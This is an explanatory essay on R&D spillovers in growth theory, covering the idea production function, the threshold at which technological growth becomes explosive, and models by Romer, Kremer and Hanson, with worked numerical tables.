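# R&amp;D spillovers and the threshold at which technological growth becomes explosive

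## The idea production function and its three growth regimes

Growth theory is the study of why output per person rises over the long run. In the United States, it has risen by roughly 2% a year for a century and a half. More machines alone cannot explain this growth, because each extra machine per worker adds less to output than the one before. Economists therefore attribute most lasting growth to technology, meaning the better ways people keep finding to use the labour and materials they have. Much new technology comes from research and development (R&D), and researchers work with what earlier researchers left them. The effect of past research on present research is called a knowledge spillover, or R&D spillover.

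Growth theorists represent the strength of the spillover with an exponent, φ (phi). When the amount of research is constant, φ determines how technology grows. If φ is below 1, the growth rate falls towards zero. If φ is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant. If φ is above 1, growth speeds up so fast that technology reaches infinity in a finite time, which is explosive growth in the strict sense.

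### Why ideas differ from other goods

In this literature, an idea is a set of instructions, such as the design of a computer chip or a method of managing warehouse stock. Economists call ideas nonrival because one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. Thomas Jefferson made this point in 1813 when he compared an idea to a flame, writing that whoever lights a taper at his "receives light without darkening me". Computers are rival goods, so a million workers need a million of them. But as Jones (2021) points out in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, somebody has to write the code of a spreadsheet program only once, and then a million workers can run it at the same time.

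*Growth and Ideas* (Jones 2004) uses a chip factory to show why nonrivalry leads to increasing returns to scale. To double its output of chips, a firm can build a second identical factory and staff it with the same kinds of workers, using the same design. Doubling the rival inputs is therefore enough to double output, and improving the design as well more than doubles it. As a result, income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, but on the number of machines per person.

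Researchers can also share knowledge without dividing it. A thousand chemists can use the whole periodic table at once. Economists therefore model the production of new ideas using the total stock of past knowledge, rather than the amount per researcher.

### The equation, term by term

The equation is the idea production function. In the general form that goes back to Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, it reads:

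dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^φ

The left side, dA/dt, is the flow of new ideas, or how much the technology level A rises per unit of time. A is the stock of useful ideas. Economists cannot count ideas directly, so they usually infer A from productivity, the output that a given amount of labour and capital yields. R is research effort, measured in researchers or in research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers. The constant δ (delta) sets the general productivity of research.

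The exponent λ (lambda) captures crowding among people doing research at the same time. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. With λ = 0.5, twice as many produce only 41% more, and doubling the flow of ideas takes four times as many researchers. The usual reason for a λ below 1 is duplication, the "stepping on toes" effect. *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Jones and Williams, 1999) gives the examples of two researchers who independently hit on the same improvement in inkjet printing, and of firms that knowingly race to be first with a more powerful computer chip. In both cases, some of the effort produces nothing new. *Introduction to Economic Growth*, the textbook by Jones and Vollrath, compares this to traffic, where each driver slows the others by a negligible amount but all of them together cause a jam. The algebra also allows a λ above 1, which would mean that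 researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way, but most models keep it at 1 or below.

The remaining parameter, φ, measures how past research affects research today. When the stock of ideas rises by 1% and research effort stays the same, the flow of new ideas changes by φ%. A positive φ means that old ideas make present research more productive. This is called the "standing on shoulders" effect, after Isaac Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants. Newton built on Kepler's work, and later physicists built on Newton's. Jones and Vollrath note that calculus, the laser and the integrated circuit all made later research more productive.

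A negative φ represents "fishing out". Each fish caught in a pond makes the next one harder to catch, and research may work the same way if people find the easy ideas first. Crop breeding seems to be an example. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) compared the growth of corn yields with research on corn between 1969 and 2009, and their two estimates imply a φ of about −3.5 and −6.2. A constant research effort added less and less to yields, even in absolute terms.

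Both effects can operate in the same field, and φ measures their net effect, so φ = 0 when they cancel exactly.

The phrase "ideas are getting harder to find" can mean two things. In the stricter sense, called fishing out, φ is below 0 and the same research effort yields a smaller absolute gain each year. In the weaker sense, φ is below 1 and the same effort yields a smaller percentage gain. Computer chips fit only the weaker sense. Bloom and colleagues calculate that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, yet their figures put φ for chips at about 0.8. Each researcher adds more transistors per chip than a predecessor did, but the increase is a smaller percentage of the number already there.

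### Spillovers over time and spillovers between firms

In much of economics, "R&D spillover" instead means knowledge that leaks from one firm or industry to another, so that a competitor profits from research it did not pay for. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, discusses such spillovers in connection with the economist Salomé Baslandze's work on information technology. Better access to other people's knowledge helps high-tech firms, which depend on outside ideas, more than it helps textile firms. It also helps firms take each other's customers, which weakens the incentive to innovate.

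These leaks affect how much research firms choose to do, and therefore R. Faster diffusion may also make all research more productive, which would raise δ. Neither effect changes φ, which measures how much past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. If a single company did all the world's research, there would be no leaks between firms, but the company's past discoveries would still make its scientists' work easier or harder.

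The two are connected in that firms ignore both. Jones and Williams treat "standing on shoulders" as a benefit that no firm can charge future researchers for. They distinguish it from two other gaps between private and social gain: an inventor captures only part of what a new product is worth to its buyers, and may gain profits that used to go to the maker of an older product. All three affect whether an economy does too much or too little research, but only the spillover over time affects whether growth fades or explodes.

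### What happens when research effort is constant

Divide the idea production function by A and the left side becomes the growth rate of technology, g:

g = δ · R^λ · A^(φ−1)

Many authors write the last term as A^(−β), with β = 1 − φ. The difficulty exponent β measures how quickly percentage progress gets harder as technology advances. It is positive when φ is below 1.

Now hold R constant and choose units so that A starts at 1. If growth starts at the rate g0, then at any later time

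g = g0 · A^(φ−1)

and everything depends on the sign of φ − 1. Solving for A as a function of time t gives

A(t) = [1 + (1 − φ) · g0 · t]^(1/(1−φ))

for every φ except 1, where the solution is the ordinary exponential A(t) = e^(g0 · t). For φ above 1 the bracket shrinks as time passes. It hits zero, and A becomes infinite, at time

t* = 1/((φ − 1) · g0).

The threshold is at 1 because, in the solution, the reciprocal of the growth rate, 1/g, changes by 1 − φ every year. If growth starts at 2% a year, 1/g starts at 50. With φ = 0.5, it rises by 0.5 a year and reaches 75 after fifty years, which is a growth rate of 1.33%. With φ = 1, it stays at 50. With φ = 1.5, it falls by 0.5 a year and reaches zero after a hundred years, when the growth rate becomes infinite.

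The table follows six economies that all start with A = 1 and growth of 2% a year.

| φ | A after 50 years | Growth rate in year 50 | A after 100 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.59 | 0.5% | 1.91 | growth fades |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.0% | 3.00 | growth fades |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.33% | 4.00 | growth fades |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.0% | 7.39 | constant 2% growth |
| 1.1 | 2.87 | 2.22% | 9.31 | infinite in year 500 |
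| 1.5 | 4.00 | 4.0% | infinite | infinite in year 100 |

Below the threshold, A grows polynomially, as a power of time. Its growth rate falls, but A doesn't stagnate. It eventually passes any given level, though each doubling takes longer than the last. Jones and Vollrath illustrate this with the simple case of φ = 0, where a constant number of researchers produces, say, 100 new ideas every year. If the world starts with 5,000 ideas, the stock grows by 2% in the first year. Fifty years later the stock is 10,000, and the same 100 ideas add only 1%.

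At φ = 1, each doubling takes the same time, about 35 years at 2% annual growth. Paul Romer chose this value in his 1990 model, the best known of the early ones.

Above the threshold, each doubling takes less time than the last. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, explain the blow-up using the case φ = 2, where the growth rate is proportional to A. The growth rate therefore doubles whenever A does, so if the first doubling takes one period, the second takes half a period, the third a quarter, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into two periods. In the table's last case, the doublings take 29 years, then 21, then 15, each about 0.71 times as long as the one before, and the infinite series adds up to 100 years.

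In the rows near the threshold, A reaches 7.39 after a century with φ = 1 and 9.31 with φ = 1.1, and the growth rate in the second case has risen only from 2% to 2.5%. Growth in any real productivity series fluctuates by more than that, so an observer could hardly tell the two economies apart for the first hundred years, even though A becomes infinite in year 500 with φ = 1.1.

### What happens when research effort grows

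In reality research effort has grown for a long time, and growing effort changes the picture on both sides of the threshold.

When φ is below 1, growth in the number of researchers offsets the growing difficulty of percentage gains, and technological growth settles at a constant rate instead of fading. That rate is λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, r, and it is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) argue that r matters more in growth models than λ or β separately. Jones (2021) roughly estimates that β is 3 for the American economy if λ is 1, which makes r one third, so productivity doubles once for every three doublings of research. As φ rises towards 1, β approaches zero and r grows without limit.

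At φ = 1 there is no growing difficulty left to offset, so a rising research effort feeds straight into a rising growth rate. Write m for the rate at which R^λ grows. The growth rate of technology is then g0 · e^(m·t), itself an exponential, and

A(t) = exp[(g0/m) · (e^(m·t) − 1)].

This is double-exponential growth. If g0 and m are both 2%, the growth rate rises from 2% to 5.4% after fifty years and to 14.8% after a hundred, while A rises to 5.6 and then to about 595. A becomes enormous but remains finite at every date.

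When φ is above 1, a blow-up occurs even if research effort is constant, but growing effort brings the date forward, often by a lot. If R^λ grows at 2% a year, the blow-up comes in year 55 instead of year 100 for φ = 1.5, and in year 120 instead of year 500 for φ = 1.1.

Authors use "explosion" and "explosive" for both kinds of acceleration, which causes much confusion. Aghion and colleagues call it a "Type I" growth explosion when the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at any given time, and a "Type II" explosion when output becomes infinite at a finite date. Only Type II is explosive growth in the strict sense. They find both ideas among writers on a technological singularity. Vernor Vinge seems to have had Type II in mind, and Ray Kurzweil, who expects the singularity around 2045, Type I. Trammell and Korinek adopt the labels and assign φ = 1 with growing research to Type I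 and φ above 1 to Type II. Double-exponential growth is just one form of Type I, since research effort that rose linearly would also raise the growth rate without bound, but more slowly.

How fast an economy grows over a few decades is a poor guide to its type of growth. In year 50, the double-exponential path above is at 5.6, while the explosive path for φ = 1.5 and constant research is at 4. The double-exponential path stays ahead until about year 94, six years before the explosive path becomes infinite.

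(A warning for readers of the originals: Aghion and colleagues write the equation as dA/dt = A^(1+φ), so their φ is smaller by 1 than the φ used here and their threshold lies at zero.)

### Does the threshold depend on units?

Ideas have no natural unit, as Bloom and colleagues acknowledge. They define an idea as something that raises productivity by a constant percentage, but they call this only a convenient definition. In Jones's 2021 model, productivity equals the stock of ideas raised to some power, so one economist might reasonably use A for the stock and another for productivity. If that choice could move φ from one side of 1 to the other, the three regimes would merely reflect how economists define A.

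It cannot. Suppose that someone measures technology as B = A^k, with k any positive number. By the chain rule, B follows an idea production function of the same form, with a new constant and a new spillover exponent φ′ that satisfies

1 − φ′ = (1 − φ)/k.

Measuring technology by a positive power of A divides 1 − φ by that power, which can change its size but not its sign. φ therefore stays on the same side of 1, or exactly at 1 if it started there. The blow-up date doesn't change either. With φ = 1.5 and initial growth of 2%, the date is year 100. Measuring technology by the square of A raises the initial growth rate to 4% and lowers the exponent to 1.25, and the formula again gives 1/(0.25 × 0.04) = 100.

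Almost everything else about φ does depend on units. A φ of −2 becomes 0 if k is 3 and 0.5 if k is 6, so one economist may report fishing out and another standing on shoulders, and both may be right about the same history. Estimates of β and r shift in the same way, which matters when comparing fields. Bloom and colleagues find a β of 3.4 for the whole American economy and 0.2 for computer chips, a seventeenfold gap. But research productivity, meaning percentage growth per researcher, fell at broadly similar rates, by 5.3% and 6.8% a year. The gap in β arises because transistor counts are a much more stretched-out measure than national productivity, growing by about 35% a year compared with less than 2%.

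This argument covers powers of A, but other changes of scale can change the growth regime. If technology grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, so a φ of 1 for A becomes a φ of 0 for log A. Erdil and colleagues point out that for many measures of efficiency it is unclear whether the measure itself, its logarithm or its exponential should serve as A. Progress in the chess program Stockfish, for example, can be measured as higher playing strength or as a fall in the computing time needed to reach a given strength. Their rule is to pick the scale on which exponentially growing research should eventually produce exponentially growing technology. This is sensible for estimating r, but it assumes that φ is below 1, which is the question here, because exponentially growing research produces exponential technology growth only in that case. No change of scale can hide a true blow-up: if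 A becomes infinite at some date, so does its logarithm.

### What infinity means in a model

No technology will ever be infinitely productive. Aghion and colleagues mention the second law of thermodynamics among the natural laws that would limit even a superhuman intelligence. Groth (2016), in the lecture note *Robustness issues and scale effects*, excludes the explosive case from his analysis because such a model "could only temporarily describe reality".

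That is a fair description, but "temporarily" can mean a long time. With φ = 1.5, A is 4 in year 50, 100 in year 90 and 10,000 in year 99. It passes a million five weeks before the end, and the next doubling takes eleven days. The equation must fail somewhere along that path, because experiments take time or materials run short, or because φ itself falls as the easy discoveries run out. We can't tell from the mathematics whether it would fail at a technology level twice today's or a million times today's.

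Groth observes that polynomial growth has the same defect in the other direction. With φ = 0.5 and growth of 2% today, running the formula backwards puts the technology level at zero exactly a hundred years ago. This means that the equation with those numbers describes a limited period, and nobody rejects the model because of it. Likewise, a blow-up date means that the model stops applying at some point before that date.

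## Exactly proportional spillovers in the first models, 1962–1992

Around 1990, the leading growth models all had a φ of exactly 1, unlike earlier models. In the models of the 1960s, income per person could keep growing only while the population grew, which some economists found odd. With a φ of 1, a constant population can sustain growth, but the growth rate depends on its size.

### Growth tied to population in the 1960s

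Kenneth Arrow's 1962 paper, *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*, has no research sector. Firms learn as they invest, and what they learn becomes public. In a simplified version of the model, the technology level is A = K^m, where K is all the capital that firms have built so far and m measures how strongly they learn from building it. On a balanced growth path, capital grows at the rate of technology growth, g, plus the rate of labour force growth, n. Technology therefore grows at m · (g + n), and solving for g gives

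g = m · n/(1 − m).

With m = 0.5 and a labour force growing by 1% a year, output per person also grows by 1% a year. If the labour force stops growing, growth in output per person falls towards zero. The formula no longer applies at m = 1, where a constant labour force can sustain growth and a growing one makes growth speed up without end. Groth (2016), in *Perspectives on Learning by Doing and Learning by Investing*, likewise finds balanced growth both when the exponent is below 1 and the labour force grows, and when the exponent is exactly 1 and the labour force is constant.

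Edmund Phelps in 1966 and William Nordhaus in 1969 modelled the production of knowledge explicitly. According to Jones's history of the field, both found that population growth drives long-run growth in income per person, because a larger population can produce more ideas and everyone can use every idea. All three forerunners tied growth to population growth, though Nordhaus called this a "peculiar result". Phelps soon accepted it, writing in 1968 that he would not go back and halve the world's past population "for fear of losing Mozart in the process".

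Work on ideas and growth then faltered for over a decade. In Jones's view, this was partly because economists had no convenient way to model imperfect competition until Michael Spence, Avinash Dixit and Joseph Stiglitz developed one in the late 1970s.

### Romer's 1986 model: growth that speeds up

In *Increasing Returns and Long-Run Growth*, Romer (1986) thought it implausible that income per person always grows faster where the population grows faster. His model has a fixed population. A firm's output depends on its own knowledge, k, and on the knowledge of all firms combined, K, because no firm can keep its discoveries entirely secret. In his worked examples, output is k^ν · K^γ, where ν is at most 1 but ν + γ is more than 1. A firm that expands its knowledge alone gets no increasing returns, so competition among many firms is possible. When all firms expand their knowledge, output rises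 more than proportionally. If ν + γ is 1.5, doubling every firm's knowledge multiplies output by about 2.8.

Such returns could easily produce explosive growth. If firms invested a fixed share of output in research and each unit invested produced one unit of knowledge, the flow of new knowledge would be proportional to k^1.5. This is the explosive case of φ = 1.5 with constant research effort.

Romer ruled this out by capping how fast knowledge can grow, however much a firm spends. He gave the example of nuclear fusion, where twenty years of moderate spending might yield a usable technology but no amount of spending would yield one by next year. Growth can then speed up for ever without exceeding a fixed limit. In one of his examples, the growth rate of output rises towards ν + γ times the maximum growth rate of knowledge. If knowledge can grow by at most 2% a year and ν + γ is 1.5, output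 growth approaches 3% a year.

Romer thought the historical record favoured rising growth rates. He looked at the country with the highest productivity in each period, because other countries can grow by imitation. Output per hour fell slightly in the Netherlands between 1700 and 1785. It then grew by 0.5% a year in Britain from 1785 to 1820, by 1.4% a year there from 1820 to 1890, and by 2.3% a year in the United States from 1890 to 1979. The trend is much less clear over shorter periods. For growth in American income per person, Romer could reject the hypothesis of no upward trend using data from 1800 onwards, but not using data from 1870 onwards.

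### Research, designs and profits in Romer's 1990 model

In *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), Romer explains a flaw in his own 1986 model. A firm in a perfectly competitive market spends all its revenue on workers, machines and other rival inputs, so it has nothing left to pay for a design. For firms to do research for profit, somebody must be able to charge more than the cost of production. Romer therefore gave inventors a monopoly over the goods they invent.

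The economy in this model has a fixed number of skilled people, who either do research or help make final goods. The technology level A is the number of designs, each for a different kind of machine. New machines add to the existing range without making old ones obsolete.

Research comes first. Every researcher has free access to all existing designs and produces δ · A new ones a year. Adding up over research effort R, which Romer measures by the researchers' education and training, gives

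dA/dt = δ · R · A.

This is the idea production function with both λ and φ equal to 1. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, g = δ · R, so growth is proportional to the number of researchers.

A manufacturer then buys the design, takes out a patent that never expires and rents out the machine at a price above its cost. Manufacturers bid for the design until its price, which goes to the researchers, equals the present value of all future profits from the machine. If a machine will earn a profit of $1 million a year for ever and the interest rate is 5%, its design sells for $20 million.

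The patent protects only one of the design's two uses. Nobody else may make a patented widget, but other inventors may read the patent application and learn something that helps them design, in Romer's example, a "wodget". They pay nothing for this, so the spillover over time is an externality, one of two reasons the market in this model does too little research. The other is that monopoly profits fall short of what a new machine adds to output.

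R stays constant because pay rises at the same rate in research and goods production. A researcher's pay is the price of a design times the number of designs produced, δ · A, so it rises in proportion to A. Pay in goods production does too, because skilled people there work with an ever larger range of machines. Neither occupation draws people from the other, so growth continues at a constant rate. If φ were below 1, percentage gains would become harder and research pay would fall behind, so people would move from research into manufacturing.

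Romer cites some historical evidence for the profit motive. The economic historian Kenneth Sokoloff found that patenting in the early nineteenth-century United States rose sharply in counties that gained a canal or a navigable river. Inventors apparently responded to access to larger markets. This finding supports the part of the model that explains how much research people do, but it has no bearing on φ.

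### Romer on assuming linearity

Romer compares an engineer working today with an equally educated one from a hundred years ago. Today's engineer is more productive because of what others have discovered since. Most economists would accept this, but φ = 1 is a much stronger claim. If technology, A, has grown by 2% a year, it is now 7.4 times as high, and φ = 1 implies that today's engineer produces exactly 7.4 times as many designs a year. With φ = 0.5, today's engineer would produce only 2.7 times as many.

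Romer acknowledged that, because the flow of designs is linear in A, "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the model". If research productivity rose less than proportionally with A, growth would slow down. He said this kind of theory could not answer the empirical question of whether research opportunities were running out. He chose linearity because he saw no sign of this in recent history and because it made the mathematics easier.

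He also argued that the choice hardly mattered for his purpose. He wanted to know what makes A grow faster or slower, and thought that assumptions about a far future with a vastly higher A had little effect on the answer. This is reasonable if φ is close to 1, as the numerical example below shows, but less so if φ is well below 1. The only alternative Romer discusses is weaker spillovers. He does not consider a φ slightly above 1, which would make growth explosive even with his fixed number of researchers. Robert Solow, whose own growth model dates from 1956, later objected to theories that need returns to be exactly constant.

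### Quality improvements lead to the same equation

New products often replace old ones, which cannot happen in Romer's model. Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, in their 1991 book *Innovation and Growth in the Global Economy*, and Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, in their 1992 paper *A Model of Growth through Creative Destruction*, modeled this replacement. In both models, researchers try to improve on the best existing version of a product. Whoever succeeds takes over the market and earns monopoly profits until somebody else brings out a better version.

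Suppose each success makes the product 10% better and a certain number of researchers achieve one success every five years on average. Quality then grows by about 1.9% a year. Doubling the number of researchers reduces the average time between successes to two and a half years, and quality grows by about 3.8% a year. In general, the average growth rate is the number of successes per year times the logarithm of the improvement factor, here 1.1. Since successes per year are proportional to the number of researchers, growth is too.

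This equation contains no φ, but the models have a φ of 1. Each innovator improves on the last innovator's product, so a 10% improvement is a larger absolute gain the better the product already is. The hundredth improvement takes as much research as the first, even though the product is by then more than 12,000 times as good as the original. The absolute gain from a given research effort therefore rises exactly in proportion to the quality already reached, which is what φ = 1 means.

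Growth is proportional to the number of researchers in both models. In Romer's 1990 model the market always does too little research, while in the creative-destruction model it may do too much, because innovators also take profits from the firms they replace.

### Subsidies, population and the strong scale effect

Jones (1998), in *Growth*, reduces all these models to a common core. Let L be the population and s the share of it that works in research, so that the number of researchers is s · L. If output per worker is proportional to A, income per person grows at the rate

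g = δ · s · L.

If an economy has 1 million researchers and grows 2% a year, each researcher adds two millionths of a percentage point to the growth rate. If the number of researchers doubles to 2 million and stays there, growth rises to 4% and stays there. Technology then doubles every 17 years instead of every 35. After a century it is 55 times its starting level, compared with 7.4 times without the extra researchers.

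One way to double the number of researchers is to double s. A research subsidy that draws people out of other work raises growth for as long as it lasts. The models are called fully endogenous because policy can change the long-run growth rate. In Romer's model, subsidising research has the same effect on growth as raising δ, while subsidising ordinary investment in machines has no effect. A subsidy for machines makes new designs more profitable, but it also raises the pay of skilled people in manufacturing. These two effects cancel exactly, although Romer notes that they would not if the equations were slightly different.

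How long the gain lasts depends on φ. Suppose that research effort doubles once and then stays constant, so that growth jumps from 2% to 4%. With φ = 0.9, growth is still 3.3% after fifty years, close to the 4% that φ = 1 would give. With φ = 0.5, growth is back at 2% after fifty years. It would have fallen to 1.3% without the extra research, so some of the gain remains, but the gap continues to shrink. A government planning a few decades ahead could treat φ = 0.9 as 1, but it would badly overestimate the benefit if it did the same with φ = 0.5.

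The other way to double the number of researchers is to double L while s stays the same. A larger economy then grows faster, which is the strong scale effect. Policy cannot raise s above 1, because it is a share, but the models put no limit on L. If the population keeps growing, the growth rate of income per person keeps rising. The table shows what happens when the number of researchers grows by 2% a year.

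| Year | Researchers | Growth rate of technology | Technology level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 2% | 1 |
| 35 | 2 million | 4% | 2.7 |
| 69 | 4 million | 8% | 20 |
| 104 | 8 million | 16% | 1,097 |

This growth is only double-exponential, although Jones calls it explosive. Slower population growth slows the acceleration but doesn't stop it. If the number of researchers grew by 1% a year, the growth rate would double every 69 years instead of every 35.

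Romer avoided the acceleration in 1990 by holding both population and total human capital fixed. He also argued that population was the wrong measure of an economy's size. In his model, growth depends on the number of skilled people, so a large country with little education gains nothing from its size, and China or India would benefit from trade with the rest of the world despite their large populations. The scale effect of skilled people is even stronger than the simple formula implies. With logarithmic utility, a discount rate of 2% and convenient values for the other parameters, an economy with 3 million skilled people puts 1 million of them into research and grows by 2% a year. If the number of skilled people doubles to 6 million, 2.5 million go into research and growth rises to 5%. Below 1 million skilled people, nobody does research and there is no growth.

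Measuring size by skills does not remove the predicted acceleration. Romer observed that total human capital and the share of it in research were surely higher in his day than ever before. With φ = 1 and no offsetting fall in δ, growth should therefore have been speeding up. Jones found this strongly at odds with twentieth-century evidence.

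## Explosive growth from a population that rises with technology, 1960–2020

In the leading growth models of around 1990, population affected technology, but technology did not affect population. For most of history, however, better farming fed more people, who in turn found more ideas. With both effects, growth can explode even if φ is far below 1.

### A doomsday date for world population

In 1960, three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published an article in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Biologists usually assumed that an animal population grows more slowly as it gets more crowded, because the animals compete for food. The three engineers suggested that people are different, because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might grow faster.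 They fitted an equation of this kind to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The result was close to

population = 179 billion / (years left until late 2026).

On this curve, the population doubles each time the remaining years halve. It doubles between 1960 and 1993, again by 2010 and again by 2018, and it becomes infinite in November 2026, give or take five and a half years. This means the population's growth rate is proportional to its size.

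Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, points out that the three had no economic model behind their equation and presumably meant the forecast as a joke. But the curve held up for decades. Umpleby's 1987 note in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and according to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the forecast date. The curve and the actual population diverged around 2000. By 2020 the curve predicted about 27 billion people, while the actual population was below 8 billion.

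### Kremer's model

Kremer supplied an economic explanation for the curve. In his model, people produce output Y from land and labour. The amount of land never changes, so he sets it to 1, which leaves

Y = A · p^α

where A is technology, p is population and α (alpha) is the exponent on labour. Since α is below 1, each extra person on the same land adds less output than the one before, and income per person, A/p^(1−α), falls as the population rises.

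Kremer then adds Thomas Malthus's assumption that population grows when income per person is above subsistence and shrinks when it is below. In the simplest version, population adjusts instantly, so income per person stays at subsistence. The population is then proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Kremer takes land's exponent, 1 − α, to be about one third, partly because landlords who rented out land for a share of the crop usually received less than half of it. With α = 2/3, population rises with the cube of technology, so if technology doubles, the land supports eight times as many people at the same income per person.

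Finally, Kremer assumes that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are, and that φ = 1. Technology then grows at the rate δ · p. Because population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, its growth rate is

δ · p/(1 − α),

which is proportional to population, as on von Foerster's curve. With a fixed number of researchers, φ = 1 would give steady exponential growth. Here the number of potential inventors rises with technology, so growth explodes.

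The prediction applies to the world, not to individual countries, because ideas cross borders. Kremer's example is Belgium, which is rich despite having fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), because it can use technology invented elsewhere.

### How low the threshold falls

Kremer also worked out the model for other values of φ and λ, using the general idea production function with population as research effort. Subsistence makes A proportional to p^(1−α), so we can replace A with population throughout. The growth rate of population is then proportional to

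p^(λ − (1−α)(1−φ)).

If this exponent is positive, a larger population grows faster and the model explodes. Rearranging gives the condition

φ + λ/(1−α) > 1.

The second term measures how technology affects the flow of new ideas through population. A 1% rise in technology raises the population by 1/(1−α)%, and the larger population raises the flow of new ideas by λ/(1−α)%. The threshold for explosive growth is still 1, but it now applies to the sum of the two terms, so growth can be explosive even if the direct spillover φ is below 1.

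With α = 2/3 and λ = 1, the second term is 3, so growth explodes if φ is above −2. The table shows what happens each time technology doubles and the population becomes eight times as large.

| φ | New ideas per year | Growth rate of technology | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 times as many | 8 times as high | explodes |
| 0 | 8 times as many | 4 times as high | explodes |
| −1 | 4 times as many | twice as high | explodes |
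| −2 | twice as many | unchanged | constant exponential growth |
| −2.1 | 1.87 times as many | 0.93 times as high | growth fades |

At φ = −1, fishing out is severe. When technology doubles, each person finds only half as many ideas, but eight times as many people are looking. At φ = −2.1, a value that later research on the American economy suggests, the extra people don't quite make up for the growing difficulty, but the growth rate falls by only 7% with each doubling of technology.

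The threshold for φ depends on the other two parameters. If duplication lowers λ to 0.5, the threshold is −0.5. If the model includes capital that people accumulate as the economy grows, the relevant parameter is land's share of output. Kremer gives 0.1 as an example, which puts the threshold at −9 when λ = 1.

The threshold also depends on how A is measured. It is −2 when A multiplies the whole of output, but −1 for the same economy when A measures how much technology raises the efficiency of labour. Any estimate of φ therefore has to use the same units as the threshold.

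### A million years of population figures

Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population, which rise from 125,000 in one million BC to 5.3 billion in 1990. The figures before 10,000 BC come from the ecologist Edward Deevey, and those from 10,000 BC to 1900 from an atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. For each of 37 periods, Kremer compared the population at the start with its average growth rate until the next estimate.

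Annual population growth was 0.52 percentage points higher for every additional billion people, with a standard error of 0.03. There should have been no such relationship if technology had grown at a rate unrelated to population. The fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model predicts. Leaving out the data from before 200 BC raised the slope only to 0.54. With the 3 billion people of 1960, a slope of 0.52 implies growth of 1.6% a year and an infinite population 63 years later, in 2023.

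Recent centuries, when population and growth were both high, strongly influence that slope. But the acceleration began long before the Industrial Revolution. By Kremer's figures, population grew by less than 0.00073% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from then to the year 1, and by 0.073% a year from then to 1600. Over such long periods, even large errors in the population estimates change the growth rate little. If 8 million people were alive in 10,000 BC instead of the 4 million in the data, growth over the next ten thousand years was 0.031% a year instead of 0.037%.

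The population figures constrain φ much less. When Kremer estimated the exponent on population instead of assuming it was 1, he got values between about 0.9 and 1.4. Many combinations of φ and λ produce an exponent of 1. One is φ = 4 and λ = 0, in which case the production of new ideas depends on existing ideas but not on the number of people. Kremer uses modern data to rule this out. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, which with φ = 4 should have made its growth rate eight times as high, but nothing close to that happened. He rejects any φ above 1 for the same reason.

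He estimated both parameters by combining the historical exponent of 1 with modern productivity growth of 2% a year and population growth of 1%. This gives φ = 0.4 and λ = 1.2. The value of λ is problematic because it is above the usual limit of 1. The result is also sensitive to the historical exponent. If it were 0.5 and λ were 1, φ would be −0.5.

### Land masses separated by rising seas

Kremer's other test compares regions. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the sea level and flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island near Tasmania. If the regions started with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more potential inventors and should have advanced faster.

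By 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while the people of mainland Australia were hunter-gatherers. The Tasmanians had no boomerangs, spear-throwers or bone tools. The population of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated it. The table gives Kremer's figures for population density and the densities his model predicts when he sets research productivity to match the Old World.

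| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² in 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (matched) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

If technology had nothing to do with population, the chance that the four inhabited regions would rank in the same order by technology as by size would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included. The match is suggestive, but five cases are very few. Larger land masses also had more kinds of wild plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same ranking even if population had no effect on invention.

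Kremer's model is wrong about the Americas by a factor of six. It also matches the Old World only if research is about six times as productive as the world population figures suggest. Kremer thinks errors in the estimates for 10,000 BC may explain part of this. The model also assumes that people never forget a technology, but Tasmanians once made bone tools and later lost the skill.

### Hanson's stages and Roodman's curve

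Once incomes rise above subsistence, population is no longer a good measure of technology, so later researchers turned to total world output. DeLong (1998) estimated output back to one million BC using Kremer's population figures.

Hanson (1998, revised 2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, used these estimates with different figures for early population. He described history as a few stages, each with its own constant growth rate. A sum of four exponential curves fitted the data with an average error of 1.8%. The best single hyperbola, the kind of curve von Foerster used, had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. In Hanson's preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting stage and every 909 years in the farming stage, and its doubling time in the industrial stage is approaching 6.3 years.

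Four exponentials have eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has at most three, so some of the improvement in fit was inevitable. Hanson's stages are also consistent with further acceleration. If the next transition sped up growth by as much as earlier ones did, output would double every one to three weeks. He thought such a stage could begin within a century, but he was extrapolating from only three transitions, including one from the growth of animal brains to the spread of human hunters.

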